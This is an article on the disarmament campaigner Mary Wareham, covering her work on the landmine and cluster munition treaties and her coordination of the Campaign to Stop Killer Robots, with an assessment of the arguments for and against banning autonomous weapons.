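# Mary Wareham and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

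## Landmines and cluster munitions, 1995 to 2011

Mary Wareham is a New Zealand disarmament campaigner who worked on the treaties banning antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). She then coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, from its founding in 2012 until March 2021. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it uses sensor data to determine which specific targets to attack and when, and attacks them without further human action.

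Wareham matters to the debate on autonomous weapons largely because of her earlier experience. By 2012 she had spent about sixteen years among campaigners who had twice won a treaty by working outside the forum where governments normally discuss such weapons.

That forum is the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty framework for restricting particular weapons, whose member states meet in Geneva. They decide by consensus rather than by vote, as Topol (2016) explained in *How To Save Mankind From A New Breed Of Killer Robots*, so a single objecting state can block a decision. Major military powers are willing to take part on those terms, but any agreement can go only as far as the most reluctant of them will accept.

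Wareham's side calls its alternative approach "humanitarian disarmament." It focuses on the harm a weapon does to people rather than on the balance of forces between states, and usually works through coalitions of campaigners and willing governments. According to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the movement's emblem is the Broken Chair, a sculpture outside the UN in Geneva that represents a mine victim who has lost a leg.

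### The Ottawa Process

Wareham wrote a master's thesis on landmines at Victoria University of Wellington and graduated in 1995. She grew up during New Zealand's protests against nuclear testing and nuclear ship visits, and told the university that they gave her the idea that a principled foreign policy "comes from public pressure". She worked briefly as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament and, as Borrie and Martin Randin record in *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2006), coordinated the New Zealand Campaign Against Landmines. In February 1996 she moved to Washington to assist Jody Williams at the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Williams coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which the foundation had started with five other organisations, including Human Rights Watch.

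Wareham arrived just as the CCW was failing to agree on a ban. Its members had met in Vienna in September 1995 to discuss landmines and, unusually, had heard from survivors. One was Jerry White, an American who stepped on a mine in 1984 while hiking in the Golan Heights. He told the delegates that Syrian soldiers had laid it seventeen years before his accident. In *Framework for a Mine-Free World* (1999), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, White recalled that most delegates were respectful but that no one quite knew what to do about the survivors' needs. He found apathy when the talks resumed in Geneva in early 1996. That year the members settled for an amended protocol, which regulates antipersonnel mines and restricts those that detectors cannot find, but does not ban the weapon.

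Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. Over the next eighteen months, these governments, the ICBL and international agencies such as the Red Cross drafted a treaty and built support for it. Jackie Selebi of South Africa chaired the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, and delegates adopted the text on 18 September. World BEYOND War's *ICBL (1999) Report by Human Rights Watch* lists voting in place of consensus, access for non-governmental organisations and a supportive chair among the lessons of the campaign. A photograph published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows Wareham and four colleagues giving Selebi a T-shirt signed by campaigners, deminers and survivors.

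In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. It came into force on 1 March 1999, after Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify it. Members must stop using, producing and transferring antipersonnel mines, destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten. Those that are able to must also help mine victims.

The 1997 Nobel Peace Prize went to the ICBL and to Williams. Wareham worked for the campaign and attended the ceremony in Oslo, where, as she told her old university, she saw the prize go to the campaign and "my then boss, Jody Williams". She did not share the prize herself, though some accounts say she did; Collective 20, a writers' group that interviewed her, introduced her as a "joint recipient".

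### Landmine Monitor

The new treaty had limited provisions for detecting violations. Trevor Findlay, who ran a London research centre on verification, pointed out in the UNIDIR collection that the word "verification" does not appear in the treaty. Each member state reports on itself every year. If one member suspects another of a violation, it can ask for clarification, and a meeting of the members can then vote to send up to nine experts to investigate.

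The ICBL created Landmine Monitor in June 1998 to provide an independent check. Human Rights Watch, which Wareham had joined a month earlier, led a core group of five organisations running the project. Wareham helped to set up the monitor and coordinated its research worldwide from 1999 to 2005, according to the publisher's summary of Wareham (2006), *What if No one's Watching*.

Landmine Monitor consists of a network of researchers, a central database and an annual report. The ICBL released the first report in Maputo in May 1999, at the first meeting of the treaty's members. It was 1,100 pages long and covered every country in the world. More than eighty researchers worked on it, most of them living in the countries they wrote about. They drew on official statements, press reports and parliamentary hearings, and interviewed diplomats, refugees, survivors, soldiers and rebels, but the project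 deliberately kept its researchers out of war zones. When they found signs of a serious violation, the Monitor wrote to the government concerned before publication. The ICBL then used the findings to lobby governments and, where necessary, shame them.

Landmine Monitor was the first coordinated and sustained effort by non-governmental organisations to monitor a disarmament or humanitarian law treaty, as the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor Report 1999* (1999) noted. Its researchers had no right to enter military bases or demand documents, and could only publish their findings.

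Questions from campaigners and other governments sometimes led a state to correct what it had declared. In her chapter for Borrie and Martin Randin, Wareham describes how Ecuador declared in 2000 that it would keep 170,344 mines for "training purposes", which the treaty permits only in small numbers. The ICBL raised the figure at a meeting, other governments asked questions, and an Ecuadorian delegate called the figure an error. Ecuador cut the number to 16,000 and later to 3,970. Nigeria had said that it had no stockpile left. After an ammunition depot in Lagos caught fire in January 2002, Landmine Monitor asked about photographs that showed antipersonnel mines in the wreckage, and Nigeria eventually declared 3,364 mines.

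Other governments waited for the criticism to pass. Landmine Monitor reported serious evidence that Uganda had used mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2000. Uganda agreed to an investigation, then said it would not publish the report. Angola admitted that its forces were still laying mines after it had signed the treaty. Wareham concedes that the Angolan case shows the limits of "naming and shaming".

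Wareham also acknowledges the project's weaknesses. Most researchers were also campaigners, many worked for little or no pay, and doing both jobs wore them out. The budget of more than $1 million a year came largely from governments, sixteen of which helped fund the 2004 report, so the project depended partly on states it was monitoring. Its influence is also hard to prove, since governments rarely say why they have changed a policy. Ecuador is a fairly clear case because the number fell after a public challenge, although the account is Wareham's own.

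Wareham also made a documentary, *Disarm*, with Brian Liu, in her spare time and with money she raised herself. It premiered at a Californian film festival in July 2005. She told Horvath, in *Buried Malice*, that earlier films about landmines "had gotten a lot of things wrong". She left out celebrity spokespeople and relied mostly on people who live among mines, in Afghanistan, Iraq, Colombia, Burma and the Balkans, not all of whom agree with her. In its review, PopMatters singled out Abdul Mahfoz, an Afghan commander who works from memory to help deminers find the mines he laid and still considers them "useful military weapons".

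### The Oslo Process

Wareham left Human Rights Watch in June 2006 and was advocacy director of Oxfam New Zealand until 2008, during the negotiations on cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives over a wide area. They endanger civilians when they land in populated places and also afterwards, because many of the smaller explosives fail to go off and lie on the ground like landmines. Human Rights Watch (2008) estimated that Israel dropped 4.6 million of these smaller explosives on southern Lebanon in the 2006 war, and that up to a million did not explode.

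CCW members had discussed the problem for years without result. At their review conference in November 2006, about thirty states called for action, but the conference agreed only to hold more expert talks. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would hold its own conference. In Oslo the following February, 46 states committed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Norway, New Zealand, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Peru and the Holy See led the process with the Cluster Munition Coalition, a new alliance of campaigners.

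The Oslo process also influenced the CCW, whose members agreed in November 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. In *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, Borrie (2008) doubts that they would have agreed even to this without pressure from Oslo, and he judges their mandate weaker than the Oslo commitment in almost every way. Several American allies still valued the mandate because it kept the major users and producers in the negotiations.

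Campaigners and governments argued largely over technical evidence. Some governments wanted to exempt cluster munitions with a self-destruct mechanism, which in theory leaves no live explosives behind. At a meeting in Vienna in December 2007, Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defence research establishment and a British bomb disposal expert presented a study of the M85, one such weapon. They had combined test data with surveys of the ground in Lebanon, and concluded that the mechanism did not make the weapon acceptable. Borrie writes that the study made a strong impression on those present.

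The next meeting took place in Wareham's home city from 18 to 22 February 2008. She coordinated the national branch of the campaign, and her main concern was that the hosts would weaken the draft to gain signatures. In a statement from Oxfam New Zealand, she said it was critical not to compromise the draft in the hope of winning over the "difficult countries", and that governments should "set the bar high" and let others rise to it.

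France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland proposed exempting certain types of cluster munition from the draft treaty. Germany and Japan wanted a transition period in which states could keep using the weapons after banning them. Along with Canada, they also sought more freedom to fight alongside allies outside the treaty. Some of these governments had privately threatened to walk out. Meanwhile, people who had lost limbs to cluster bombs protested with Williams in the city's civic square. The draft survived the week unchanged, and 82 states endorsed it. The defeated proposals went to the final talks in a separate document, which carried less weight than the treaty text, according to the campaign's own release, *Historic step forward for treaty to ban cluster bombs* (ReliefWeb, 2008).

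On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Wareham had asked for a ban with "no exceptions, no loopholes and no delays", but Article 21 allows members to take part in joint military operations with states that still use cluster munitions. The United States had pressed its allies to secure this provision, and the Cluster Munition Coalition sharply criticised it.

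### The method and the great powers

In the same year Wareham, Williams and Stephen Goose, the head of arms work at Human Rights Watch, published *Banning Landmines*, a collection of essays by people who had worked on the first treaty. The first half assesses how governments had carried out that treaty, and Wareham contributed a chapter on monitoring. The second half, according to civilresistance.info's *Mary Wareham*, covers the campaign's influence on other causes, including cluster munitions and disability rights.

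Much the same approach worked in both cases. A respected government, Canada for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, took the political risk of inviting others to negotiate. Survivors and field researchers supplied evidence of harm that delegates found hard to dismiss, and a coalition in dozens of countries put pressure on each government at home. The negotiators met where no single state had a veto. Wareham came to regard the venue as almost a matter of convenience. "You can negotiate a treaty wherever you want," she told Collective 20, citing a football stadium in Dublin.

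A persistent objection to such treaties is that they do not bind the states that matter most. Rutherford observed that the Mine Ban Treaty was the first multilateral arms control treaty without the support of the major powers. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out, and by Landmine Monitor's first estimates they held at least 180 million of the world's approximately 250 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines. All three also stayed out of the Oslo Process, as did India, Israel and Pakistan. Sceptics add that the landmine ban was possible only because mines had little military value, though Mahfoz would not have agreed that their value was small. If the sceptics are right, the ban is a poor precedent for weapons that armies badly want.

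Campaigners reply that the treaties also changed the behaviour of countries that had not joined them. In the UNIDIR collection, Goose and Wareham reported that the number of countries producing antipersonnel mines had dropped from 54 to 16. Of 34 past exporters, all but Iraq had at least declared that they no longer exported. The United States, still outside the treaty, had destroyed 3.3 million of its mines. By 2005, after repeated requests from Landmine Monitor, four more states outside the treaty (Egypt, Finland, Israel and Poland) had formally renounced production. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch makes the same case for the cluster munitions treaty in his *Statement on Emerging Challenges to the Convention on Cluster Munitions intersessional meeting*. He calls the stigma on the weapon the treaty's biggest accomplishment, although he was speaking just after Lithuania had withdrawn from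 it.

The evidence for this reply is uneven. The formal renunciations are the strongest evidence, because no treaty obliged those governments to make them. The end of the export trade is weaker evidence, because military specialists had seen no major shipments since about 1995, two years before the treaty existed, and the Russian and Chinese restrictions covered only some types of mine. Estimates of new casualties fell from 26,000 a year in the late 1990s to between 15,000 and 20,000 by the middle of the next decade, but several wars had ended in the meantime, and Wareham lists the end of hostilities among the reasons armies were laying fewer mines. The treaties probably restrained some states that never joined them, but they did not bring the largest military powers under a legal ban.

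After Oxfam, Wareham returned to Human Rights Watch, working at first from New Zealand. Autonomous weapons had been on its arms division's list of concerns for years, but the staff had lacked the time and money to work on them. She later said that by 2011 they were "watching developments with growing horror".

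## Coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2012 to 2021

A few academics had worried about the same developments for years. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, first heard of military robots in 2007, when a journalist asked him about them at a press conference. He looked them up that night and spent the next six months reading military planning documents. In 2009 Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which called for international talks. Few people took notice. Sharkey compared the experience to "shouting down a wind tunnel", according to Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

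Jody Williams became interested in autonomous weapons in 2010 while reading about drones. She raised the issue with her husband, Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, and they began informal talks about a new coalition. Topol tells the story in *Attack of the Killer Robots*, her profile of Wareham, which BuzzFeed News first published in August 2016. Wareham started contacting experts and other organisations, and in 2012 she moved back to the United States. She also spent four hours talking with Sharkey at his home in Sheffield, to learn more about ICRAC and to tell him that Human Rights Watch planned to campaign against "fully autonomous weapons", its name for weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

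Human Rights Watch then invited about a dozen activists to New York, where representatives of seven organisations agreed on 19 October 2012 to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton*, her 2021 farewell article, that they had no funds, staff or website. By the following spring, a steering committee of nine organisations led the coalition. The committee included Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Williams's Nobel Women's Initiative and several groups that had worked on landmines.

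About 65 campaigners met in London on 22 April 2013 to plan their work. Williams reminded them that landmine campaigners had held their first conference in the same city twenty years earlier. Goose proposed using the same methods as the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, but warned that the task was harder because they were trying to stop "a new method of warfare" as well as a weapon. He doubted anyone could halt the general move towards autonomy, but thought governments could still set a limit before people lost control of targeting and firing. His model was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon pre-emptively.

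The public launch followed the next day, with a news conference, a briefing in Parliament and a "friendly" robot that handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Campaign launch in London*). Some sources date Wareham's role from 2012 and others from 2013 because the coalition formed in October 2012 but introduced her to the press as its "initial coordinator" only at the launch (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013 release).

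Many commentators laughed at the campaign's name. Wareham remembered that the first *New York Times* article to quote her had "squished" her between the Tea Party and the anti-war group Code Pink. She said that officials were more welcoming and that some serving officers asked why campaigners had taken so long.

### The coordinator's work

During talks in Geneva, Wareham ran the morning strategy meetings, wrote memos, got campaigners to the right rooms, handled reporters and posted on the @BanKillerRobots Twitter account. She kept the tweets polite because, she said, half the diplomats in the room were reading them. She also arranged press access and side events with UN staff. Campaign stickers helped start conversations, and in 2016 a Pentagon representative asked her for one.

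Wareham spent much of her effort on individual diplomats, hoping that those who trusted campaigners would press the case in their own capitals. Regional campaigners often had the best contacts. She partly credited Camilo Serna, from a Latin American network, for Mexico's support for a ban. She also credited a campaigner she had brought to Geneva in 2015 with winning over Egypt and Algeria, although the Campaign had already counted Egypt as a supporter in 2014. She could not afford to bring him back in 2016, and told Topol that the Campaign lacked money.

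The Campaign hired its first full-time employee only in June 2018, according to the staff page of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition's current name. Its membership grew from 44 organisations in 22 countries in November 2013 to 61 organisations in 2016. It had 76 in 32 countries by August 2018 and 172 in 62 countries by March 2021, so most of the growth came after that hire.

Wareham and her colleagues also kept "The List", a public record of states that had called for a ban. They could use it to report progress after meetings that ended without a decision, and it showed hesitant governments that they would not be alone if they joined.

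The landmine and cluster munition campaigns had relied on survivors, but a campaign for a pre-emptive ban had none. During the April 2016 talks, news came that a Harop, an Israeli drone designed to find radars and crash into them, had hit a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people. It was not clear whether the drone had been operating autonomously. Wareham thought about documenting the attack, but was careful not to call the Harop a killer robot. She explained that governments were nervous about discussing weapons they already owned, while campaigners were nervous about getting the process going at all.

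### Onto the agenda

Governments first debated autonomous weapons in May 2013 at the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended an immediate moratorium on developing the weapons. That November the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who presided over the annual meeting of CCW members, proposed three days of informal expert talks in 2014, a plan that any member could have blocked.

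Wareham addressed the meeting on 14 November. She said in the *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement* (2013) that diplomats in Geneva often spoke of going "step-by-step", but that they should treat the decision to hold talks as the first step on to a ladder, with a new CCW protocol banning the weapons at the top. Reaching Critical Will (2013), a disarmament monitoring project, reported that the members agreed to the talks the next day and lengthened them to four days. Wareham later told Collective 20 that the United States had put the talks in the CCW "because they thought they could control it".

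Eighty-six states attended the first talks, in May 2014, but took no decisions. All 18 invited experts were men, so campaigners lobbied the organisers and later gave them a nine-page binder of female candidates. In 2016, at least a dozen of the 34 speakers were women. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2014* (2014), the main common ground at the first meeting was the need for meaningful human control over targeting and attack. Nobody had officially defined "meaningful human control", and the Campaign deliberately left that to governments.

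A second round in April 2015 also ended without decisions. By the end of that year nine states backed a ban: Pakistan (the first to do so), Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Palestine and Zimbabwe. In its review of the year, *2015* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained of the CCW's "aim low and go slow approach". It saw one improvement in the members' agreement that their next meeting could recommend further work.

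### Geneva, April 2016

That meeting opened on 11 April 2016, with 94 states present and Michael Biontino of Germany in the chair. Wareham led a delegation of about 40 campaigners from a dozen organisations. Algeria and Costa Rica called for a ban on the first day. Mexico, Chile and Nicaragua followed during the week, bringing the number of states calling for a ban to 14.

The countries with the most advanced armed forces took different positions. American delegates argued that autonomy could make weapons more precise and reduce civilian casualties, and Israeli delegates saw possible military and humanitarian advantages. Britain, Russia, France and others maintained that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Wareham noted in her *Report on Activities* (2016) that China and Russia mostly reacted to what other countries said and revealed little about their own plans.

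Biontino went through four drafts of the recommendations, which diplomats debated off the record on Wednesday evening and during the Thursday and Friday lunch breaks. Campaigners could attend, and Wareham used the first session to ask for clear language on human control. The Campaign wanted "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The final text referred to "appropriate human involvement", a phrase Wareham called awkward.

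On Friday evening, the delegates agreed that the CCW's review conference in December "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). A GGE would give the talks formal status, but it would only "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Many states wanted it to meet for about six weeks over two years, but a footnote left the meeting time undecided. China's delegation was dissatisfied with the text but said it could live with it. Russia's delegation thought formal talks were premature.

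Few observers were impressed. Acheson (2016), herself a campaigner, called the mandate unambitious in *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 6*. Sayler judged in *More of the Same* that the meeting had largely repeated those of 2014 and 2015.

The Campaign had threatened to go "outside" if the CCW stalled, either to the Human Rights Council or to a separate treaty conference like those on landmines and cluster munitions. Wareham repeated the threat in her report but did not act on it. The CCW had just agreed to continue, and she told Topol that campaigners had to stick with it because it was "the process that we have got right now". She also regarded it as a "useful incubator", since both earlier campaigns had built support there before leaving.

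Leaving would also have required a government to lead, as Canada and Norway had done. Wareham described the states on her list as "mostly developing countries and the Holy See" and said, "What we need is a Western country." Without one, her threat is unlikely to have worried the major powers.

Russia was the only country to oppose the new group openly. In late September Wareham went to Moscow to answer its objections, and in December it dropped its opposition, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016*. Her visit may have helped, but dozens of other states had also supported the group. Five more Latin American countries called for a ban at the December conference, bringing the total to 19.

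### The formal talks

The conference had given the GGE ten days for 2017, but the group met for only five, in November. Its Indian chair responded to complaints about the slow pace by assuring reporters that "Robots are not taking over the world", according to AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017).

In April 2018 Austria called for a ban, giving Wareham the support from a Western country that she had been seeking. In her *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2018), she asked governments to agree that November to open negotiations. In August Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed talks on a binding treaty, and Wareham backed the proposal in her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). She said requests for more time "increasingly sound like excuses" and dismissed codes of conduct and political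 declarations as insufficient.

The consensus rule kept the proposal from going further. In March 2019 Wareham complained in another *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2019) that "a small group of states" had again limited the ambition of the majority. That August Russia and the United States rejected treaty negotiations as "premature", she recorded in Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020). The members did agree on a set of guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. One concerned "human-machine interaction", which was meant to ensure that any use of the weapons complied with international law. Wareham considered the principles inadequate because governments had written them only to guide their own discussions.

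At the end of 2019 the members scheduled four weeks of meetings over the next two years to discuss "a normative and operational framework", avoiding the word "treaty". The pandemic then disrupted the timetable. The GGE met in September 2020, when many countries again proposed treaty negotiations, but it did not meet officially again for almost a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

### AI researchers and technology workers

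The Campaign's best-known support came from an open letter that it did not organise. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". GBH (2015) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had the idea for the letter and that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, organised it. The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

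Wareham told Topol that she was delighted. A movement was taking off, she said, when people started "doing these things that you didn't know about". Five years later, in her interview with Collective 20, she called it "our 2015 letter", which gives the wrong impression, because Russell initiated it. The Campaign itself claimed only that its outreach had "helped pave the way". Campaigners probably did influence the letter. Earlier in 2015 Goose had spoken to AI researchers at a conference in Texas, and Heather Roff of ICRAC had addressed another group in Puerto Rico. The letter also used the term "meaningful human control", which campaigners had been promoting for years.

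In March 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to Google's leaders about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video footage. The letter warned that the company's work on the project could contribute to fully autonomous weapons. According to the Campaign, Google told Wareham that its software was for "non-offensive purposes" and only flagged images for people to review.

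Google's employees were protesting too. Later that year the company pledged not to pursue technologies that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", while continuing other military work. The Arms Control Association saw the pledge as evidence that employees could influence the company, but doubted that the new principles would rule out similar projects. The Campaign had not started the protest, but it let some of the protesters address CCW delegates. Amr Gaber, a Google engineer, spoke at its briefing in August 2018, and Laura Nolan, a technology worker from Dublin, spoke at another in November. According to the Campaign, Wareham also wrote to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, after he expressed concern about autonomous weapons.

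### The 2020 survey

In August 2020 Wareham turned the list into a country-by-country survey for Human Rights Watch. She included every country that had explained its views on fully autonomous weapons in a multilateral forum since 2013. She used public evidence, mainly statements to UN bodies and CCW meetings, along with official letters and policies. She also recorded which countries had attended the eight CCW meetings held between 2014 and 2019.

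She found 97 such countries, of which 44 had first spoken in 2013 and only four in 2019. Thirty wanted a ban. Another 20 CCW members had attended at least one meeting without giving an opinion, and 20 more had attended none.

Wareham was fairly strict about which countries she counted as supporting a ban. She left out Belgium and Canada because neither government had explicitly supported negotiating a treaty, although Belgium's parliament had endorsed a ban and Canada's prime minister had told his foreign minister to advance efforts towards one. The Non-Aligned Movement had called for a binding agreement, but she did not add all of its roughly 125 members to the list.

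The number is still a poor measure of how committed each government was. Bolivia was counted because of its only comment, made in 2015. China wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development or production, and Wareham told Collective 20 that China belonged on such a list only "with an asterisk". She named six countries that were investing heavily in autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only China was on the list. Austria and the Holy See were the only European states on it.

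### The handover

Wareham stepped down as coordinator in March 2021 and handed over to the Campaign's staff, but she stayed at Human Rights Watch. She had long planned to return to New Zealand, and moved earlier than planned because of the pandemic.

In *Passing the Baton* she argued that "thanks in large part to our Campaign" people now widely recognised killer robots as a serious threat to humanity. The timing partly supports her. ICRAC had been urging governments to hold talks since 2009, and they agreed seven months after the Campaign's launch. But the credit is not the Campaign's alone, because Heyns had also put the issue before the UN that spring.

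She also wrote that nearly 100 countries had acknowledged the importance of human control over the use of force, which her own survey does not quite support. The 97 countries in it had expressed some view on autonomous weapons, and most stressed human control, judgment or decision-making. But Ukraine had never given its view on removing human control, and Cameroon had not commented on calls to retain it.

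Wareham was optimistic about what would come next. Officials in key states had told her that "the wheels are turning" towards negotiations. By then, governments had held nine meetings on autonomous weapons in seven years without beginning to negotiate a treaty.

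## How Wareham argued against "killer robots", and the objections

When Wareham began coordinating the Campaign, she asked for a complete ban on a type of weapon that, in her organisation's view, did not yet exist. By the end of her eight years as coordinator, she wanted to prohibit certain kinds of autonomous weapon and require human control over the use of force in general.

The written case begins with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It came out in November 2012, a month after the Campaign was founded.

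### The case in 2012

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by how much people are involved. With a person "in the loop", a weapon fires only on command. With a person "on the loop", it can fire by itself, but someone watches and can override it. With people "out of the loop", it acts without human input. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if people were out of the loop, or if their supervision was too limited to make a difference.

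The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch's main argument was that fully autonomous weapons could not follow these rules, because the rules depend on human judgement. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, for example, a soldier has to understand what the person intends.

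Human Rights Watch also warned of an "accountability gap". If a robot killed civilians unlawfully, it would be difficult, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and nobody can punish a robot. Another argument was that robots feel no compassion, so a dictator could send them against people whom human troops might refuse to attack. There was also the concern that leaders who risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily.

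The legal argument was largely a claim about what machines cannot do, so better machines could undermine it. Britain's defence ministry had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry considered this entirely legal if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes that passage and answers it with a different argument, that proportionality is a moral judgement with no correct answer for software to find. The law leaves that judgement to human beings, who are free to choose otherwise. Article 36, a British organisation that helped found the Campaign, later wrote that "Machines don't apply legal rules" (Article 36, 2016). Engineers can program a weapon to attack anything with the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, but the commander still has to decide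 whether the attack is lawful. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on how good the technology becomes. Article 36 accepted, however, that existing law neither explicitly prohibits the weapons nor explicitly requires human control over each attack.

The more practical American objection was that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Supporters of the technology pointed out that robots do not kill out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch replied that emotions also hold soldiers back, since people are reluctant to harm someone they identify with. Sharkey was more worried about reliability. "Machines don't go wrong like humans do; they go completely wrong," he told Topol.

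Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and opposed a blanket ban, shared some of that concern. He said faults in different parts of a complex system can interact, and the damage grows while the operator looks for the error. A technology worker who had resigned over military AI said in NBC's *The killer robots are coming* that the American delegates were wrong about safety.

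These are good reasons to doubt the American claim, but they do not show that autonomous weapons would kill more civilians than soldiers do. If the weapons turned out to kill fewer, the case for a ban would have to rest mainly on accountability and on a moral objection to killing by machine. Wareham came to rely more on the moral objection.

### From a ban to rules on control

In *Stop killer robots before it's too late*, an October 2013 article for the Australian broadcaster SBS, Wareham explained the problem by comparing fully autonomous weapons with armed drones. A drone's pilot, backed by a team, decides what to target and when to fire, but in a fully autonomous weapon a machine would make those decisions. She described this as a danger governments could still prevent and asked them to make time to discuss it.

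The comparison was easy to grasp, but it made the control of drones look better than she thought it was. In 2020 she told Collective 20 that drone strikes had shown "a shocking lack of accountability", and that she expected the campaigns against drones and killer robots to come together. Her remark also weakens the argument about an accountability gap, because if nobody is held accountable for strikes that people carry out, keeping people in control will not be enough to ensure accountability.

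Some opponents thought a ban was futile. Wareham told The Awl that many in Washington's defence community considered the weapons inevitable and were "irritated that we've come along now". Williams disagreed, telling Topol that "it is always a choice". In Human Rights Watch's *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), Goose had argued for acting early because the more countries invested in the technology, the harder it would be to persuade them to give it up. Russell also saw a danger in delay, and told Topol that the talks could become "an academic discussion" if armies came to depend on the weapons first.

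When Wareham addressed the CCW on 29 August 2018, she still wanted a pre-emptive ban on weapons that would select and attack targets "without human intervention". She told the delegates that "nothing less than a ban treaty" would do. She mentioned legal, technical and security problems only briefly and emphasized morality, saying that letting machines use force in this way would be "an affront to the concept of human dignity". She also said that the public strongly objected, though she cited no survey.

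Her position was more detailed by 2 November 2020, when she issued a *Statement by Campaign Coordinator Mary Wareham* (2020) on the postponement of that month's CCW meeting. She said that "certain autonomous weapons systems" were unacceptable in themselves, such as those that use sensors to identify people and attack them automatically. She also wanted to prohibit weapons that nobody could meaningfully control, such as those too complex for their users to understand their effects, and called for a treaty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. By implication, a weapon that attacked only objects, and that its users understood and controlled, could remain legal.

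The idea already existed within the Campaign. In 2013 Article 36 had combined a ban with a legal duty to keep each attack under human control. While Wareham was still coordinator, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, told Scientific American that campaigners were lobbying for "a more general requirement" of human control over all weapons, which he contrasted with a complete ban on a particular technical capability.

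Wareham's emphasis on dignity gave her an answer to the American claim about civilian casualties. If it is wrong for a machine to select and kill a person, it remains wrong when the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. But a government that cares most about the number of deaths can reject this argument. Field research will not settle that disagreement in the way the study of the M85 helped settle the one over cluster munitions.

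She also tried to shift the burden of proof to the states developing the weapons. She told Collective 20 that they had to explain how human control worked in each system and "make the case for exempting it from prohibition". She said past treaties had worked this way. But in the CCW, those states could block a prohibition without making that case.

### The name

Topol was among those who laughed when the Campaign went public, and she admitted in her largely sympathetic profile that the campaigners "seemed insane" to her. Wareham defended the publicity, telling Topol that the "Stop Killer Robots" stickers were partly meant "to get attention, to have a conversation starter". A German representative had taken some home for his five teenagers, who stuck them on their doors to keep people out.

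The name "killer robots" also made it easy for officials to deny claims that campaigners were not making. In May 2016 Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary, said the United States was not building the Terminator. He thought "more in terms of Iron Man", where a machine makes a person more powerful but the person stays in control. The chair of the 2017 talks gave reporters a similar reassurance. Neither official addressed how much a person must know and decide before a weapon attacks.

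Calling a weapon a killer also encourages people to treat it as something that can obey or break the law. This is awkward for the Campaign, because its best legal argument is that only people can apply the law. Article 36 complained in 2016 that diplomats and experts tended to slip into treating the weapons as "agents", and *Losing Humanity* makes the same mistake in its passage on accountability, where the robot commits the crime. The name probably did help a small coalition get noticed, and the stickers are evidence of that, but they don't show any change in policy.

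### Weapons that already exist

Many armies already had weapons that could fire with little or no human involvement. In 2012 Human Rights Watch treated these as "precursors" and kept them outside the proposed ban. It relied partly on Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous robots. An automatic robot repeats a set sequence in a structured setting, like a mechanical arm painting a car, while an autonomous one uses its sensors to adjust to open and unpredictable surroundings.

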